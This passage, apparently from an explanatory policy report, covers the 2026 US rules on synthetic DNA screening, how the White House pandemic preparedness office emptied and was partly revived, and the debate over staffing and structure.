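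As before, the rules apply to people and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences research. They must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. The main change is in how a supplier qualifies:

- It must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through a screening system that NIST has verified. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers attested to their own compliance.
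- It must verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The screening systems will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- Its benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The government will phase in the requirements, which take full effect in October 2027.

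Outside experts mostly approved of the DNA screening policy, with reservations. The journalist 王 (2026) relays several of their views in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a story in Science. Drew Endy of Stanford saw the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but found some of its wording vague and regretted that it covers only federally funded scientists. Endy also doubted that NIST would get the money to do a large amount of work in a short time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

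Closing the gap for private buyers would take an act of Congress, and bipartisan bills are before both chambers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. AI companies benefit from having the main safeguard fall on another industry. But leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed the letter, and they have their own reason to want one rule for everyone, because companies that screen carefully now compete with others that skip the expense.

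Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told Science that screening was necessary but only one tool among many. She wanted more money for vaccine research, hospital readiness and other preparations that would help in any pandemic, whether it began naturally or through human action.

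## What happened to the office after Friedrichs left?

Friedrichs and Romanik were political appointees, and both left when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. OPPR had 18 people that month and was about to lose more than half of them, TIME reported, while the incoming administration had yet to fill several key pandemic posts. Trump had threatened during the campaign to close the office. Within six months it had no staff, although the law that created it remained in force.

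### The office empties

According to Romanik in Think Global Health, the new administration inherited six OPPR staff members. In March 2025 Goodman reported that only one would remain after that week, and that it was unclear whom that person reported to. The White House had also removed OPPR's pages from its website. All six had left by the end of June.

OPPR was probably easy to empty because it relied on borrowed staff. The new administration had hardly any budget to cut and could let the loans end. Accounts differ on how actively the administration emptied the office. Romanik writes that the staff "departed". A Washington Post investigation from August 2026, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, states that the White House removed them.

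Work on bird flu continued without the office. According to Goodman, by March a leading goal of the response was to lower egg prices, rather than to stop the virus spreading or prepare for a form that passes easily between people.

OPPR then had no director for more than 17 months. During that time, nobody filled the director's roles as head of the interdepartmental working group or co-chair of the body that plans medical countermeasures.

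### Gerald Parker's actual job

For much of 2025, news reports suggested that OPPR had a director. On February 6, CBS News reported that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker to head it. Parker is a veterinarian who spent 26 years in the Army and once commanded its medical research institute for infectious diseases. Under Biden, he had chaired the board that advises the government on risky biological research. The White House did not immediately answer CBS's questions. Other outlets repeated the news, including the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, CIDRAP, in *Trump names One Health expert to lead pandemic response office*. Infectious disease experts were relieved, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025).

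Parker was never appointed to lead OPPR. Romanik says he was the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response, which is close to the post Friedrichs had held before OPPR. Unnamed officials told the journalist Katherine Eban the same thing for the STAT story, which the blogger hogvet51 quotes at length in *Federal Infrastructure Devoid of Pandemic Preparedness*. The officials added that the White House had never corrected the earlier reports. As OPPR shrank, Parker took over some of its work and supervised one staff member, which may have helped the mistake persist. NOTUS was still describing him as OPPR's appointed leader in July 2026.

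Romanik could have been one of Eban's sources, so the two accounts may not be independent. But the White House's reply to Eban supports both, because it called Parker's area the "Biosecurity and Pandemic Response portfolio", which matches the NSC title.

Parker resigned in late July 2025, after about six months. He had spent much of that time trying to hire people for the NSC directorate, and Eban reported that the White House had obstructed him. He had no dedicated administrative staff by the end. His departure left the directorate with one part-time employee and OPPR with no staff.

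The White House called the claim that it had lost expertise "fake news". It said that Parker's portfolio had moved to the Homeland Security Council, which advises the president on domestic security, and that thousands of government employees worked on biosecurity risks. Neither point answers the complaint very well. A presidential memorandum that January had given the two councils a single staff, so moving the portfolio between them added no one to work on it. Several officials told Eban that the directorate was not functioning. And OPPR was supposed to coordinate the work of those thousands of agency employees.

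### Ebola and a partial revival

Over the following year the country had a record measles outbreak, hantavirus on a cruise ship and a parasite on lettuce that made thousands of people ill. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was on track by July 2026 to become the largest ever recorded, according to NOTUS.

Early that month, the administration put Sara Brenner in charge of OPPR. The White House told NOTUS that she was on loan from HHS to lead the office and to help with "the multiple ongoing outbreaks". The White House was describing an emergency assignment, but most of the director's statutory duties concern preparation before an outbreak starts. At the same time, Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had been heavily involved in the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse.

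Former officials praised both women, and one said Idowu "can do the work of two or three". But Brenner was the only person NOTUS could identify at OPPR. Bryon Cohen, a former adviser to the office, said the two deserved a full staff, and a former White House official said nobody could run OPPR "as an army of one".

Brenner is a physician trained in preventive medicine. According to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026), she had been an adviser at OSTP and worked on the federal COVID-19 response from February 2020 to May 2023, mainly on data and testing. She was then the FDA's second-ranking official until April 2026, when she left to advise Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

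Her record on vaccines is more contentious, which matters because the job includes coordinating work on them. She has said she declined a COVID-19 vaccine while pregnant because she was concerned about where its contents travel in the body. In a memo, she wrote that there was no evidence that COVID-19 vaccines benefit anyone under 18, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post*. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) that in April 2025 she told FDA officials to delay a decision on Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, which the agency approved with restrictions a month later.

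One former official told NOTUS that choosing Brenner showed the administration wanted someone it could trust at OPPR. That trust could be an advantage, since a director the president's advisers distrust would have very little influence.

It is hard to tell whether the thin White House staff slowed the American response to Ebola. *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), a brief by the health policy organization KFF, found that the United States provided money at least as quickly as in earlier outbreaks. KFF also noted that the administration had reorganized the system for responding abroad, including by eliminating the U.S. Agency for International Development, and that the consequences were unknown. The brief came out on July 28, weeks after Brenner started, so OPPR's revival probably had little to do with the speed of the funding.

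### Brenner's move to the FDA

On November 10, 2026, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as OPPR's director. The post of U.S. Coordinator for Global Health Security, which Psaki had held under Biden, was vacant.

Twenty days later, Kennedy announced that Brenner would "soon take over" as acting commissioner of the FDA, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). She could hold the post for a while, because acting agency heads can typically serve for 210 days and the Associated Press thought it increasingly unlikely that Republicans could confirm a permanent commissioner before Democrats take over the Senate in January.

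The Associated Press and CIDRAP reports on the appointment do not mention OPPR. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether Brenner will keep both jobs, who would replace her if she does not, or whether anyone joined her at the office after July. Running the FDA would leave her little time for pandemic planning. If she gives up the OPPR post and nobody takes it, the office could be empty again.

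### Has anyone used the playbook?

When OPPR was closing in 2025, its incident playbook went to the NSC. Nobody has shown publicly that the Trump administration followed it in any of the later outbreaks. The best evidence is a former official's remark to NOTUS: "I do think they have pulled it out." The official did not know how closely the White House was following the playbook, but expected Brenner and Idowu to use it.

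American Oversight, a watchdog group that has sued for records of the first Trump administration's COVID-19 response, tried to find out more. On July 16, 2026, the group filed requests with OPPR and HHS under the Freedom of Information Act, according to American Oversight (2026). It asked for:

- the playbook and the government's current pandemic plans;
- records of meetings and briefings that OPPR had convened with other agencies;
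- Brenner's messages about emerging diseases, and her communications with the White House while she was advising Kennedy;
- ethics and personnel records on her appointment.

In its announcement, the group said the administration had "reportedly departed" from earlier playbooks. This claim is stronger than what the former official told NOTUS, and the group did not identify the reports it meant. It has not announced the results of the requests.

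The playbook relies on the NSC to call the agencies together, but for some of the time after Parker left, the council's biosecurity directorate had only one part-time employee. Someone else at the NSC could have called the meeting, but would have had less experience with the next steps.

### The argument over the staff cuts

Romanik's main charge is that the administration broke the law. She argues that Congress required the White House to have the office and that leaving it without a director or staff defied that "legal obligation". Her case is weaker on staffing levels, because the statute sets no minimum and a very small office does not violate it. But the working group still had to meet regularly, and the second report on lessons from past outbreaks was due around the middle of 2026, when OPPR had been empty for a year.

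The other charge is that the White House lost its experts just as AI was making biology more dangerous. Three former officials, two of whom had worked for both Biden and Trump, told the Post that up to 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. That figure is higher than any count of OPPR alone and presumably includes the NSC's team. After the cuts, at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity, according to three former officials.

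The Post's sources described the people who filled in:

- a junior fellow without a security clearance;
- a part-time worker from the research organization Rand;
- two CIA employees with little expertise in the subject;
- an Air Force doctor who had been a consultant to the White House medical office.

All of these sources were anonymous, and former staff have an interest in showing that their jobs mattered. The White House did not dispute the numbers, but it also did not address the Post's questions about staffing.

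The Post also reported that reorganizations had broken up the units that handled biological threats at the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Most of the staff meant to coordinate the agencies had gone, but federal spending on biosecurity changed much less. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year back in office, though the administration proposed further cuts.

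In reply, a White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening Biden's rules on DNA orders, which the official called inadequate and technically limited despite the number of people who had worked on them. That was a fair criticism of the old rules, and the administration eventually replaced both them and the research policy despite the small staff. But a former official told NOTUS that the replacements were so late because of constant turnover at the NSC and OSTP.

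By August 2026 the White House was also paying more attention to the danger from AI again, but officials had far fewer specialists to advise them than in 2024. OpenAI had recently held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies, according to the Post. Politico reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official.

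### Should the office be separate?

The administration defends its structure by saying that the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council handle pandemic preparedness "together". The White House told NOTUS that this arrangement covers both global and domestic needs.

Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat*, published in September 2026, is more sympathetic to the reorganization than most of the former officials are. Presidents have arranged this work in different ways since at least the 1918 influenza pandemic, it argues, so a new structure is not in itself evidence that the country is less prepared. Keeping OPPR separate had divided pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefense, which the NSC handled. But the article also holds that the staff cuts left too few officials to do the work, and that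 this "does not serve President Donald Trump well". (It takes its staff numbers from the Post, so it does not confirm them independently.)

OPPR and the NSC team did divide the work under Biden. They seem to have managed this reasonably well, but a single team would have had less to negotiate. That is a weak argument for the current arrangement, though, because the work is hardly less divided now that three councils and a revived OPPR share it.

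The Atlantic Council article recommends putting the national security adviser in charge of biodefense and giving the NSC more staff for it. The adviser has the rank to make departments cooperate, but the current adviser, Marco Rubio, is also secretary of state, so a deputy would have to do most of the work. The article also calls for a new version of the National Biodefense Strategy, last updated in 2022.

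A working group made a similar proposal in a February 2026 report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2026). It wants a White House Office of Biopreparedness inside the NSC, with authority to integrate federal biopreparedness budgets. That authority would fix one of OPPR's main weaknesses, since Friedrichs could advise on agencies' spending but not direct it.

In 2025, OPPR emptied even faster than the NSC directorate, although only OPPR was established by statute. This weakens the usual objection to relying on the NSC, which is that a president can close one of its directorates at will, as happened in 2018. OPPR's statute left the White House with an office to reopen when Ebola spread, and it gives Congress specific duties to ask about, but it could not make the president staff the office. A separate appropriation might have made OPPR harder to empty, but Congress had never given it one.

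### Friedrichs' view

Leading OPPR was Friedrichs' last government job. He told the Post in August 2026 that the Trump administration's cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He was judging the dismantling of an office he had built, but the former officials who spoke to NOTUS, including some who praised the new appointees, also worried about preparedness.

Friedrichs also worried about losing the benefits of AI in biology. "We're on the cusp of curing some of the banes of humanity," he said. He argued that the country could squander this enormous opportunity if the government lacks the strong leadership and expertise needed to balance safety against progress.
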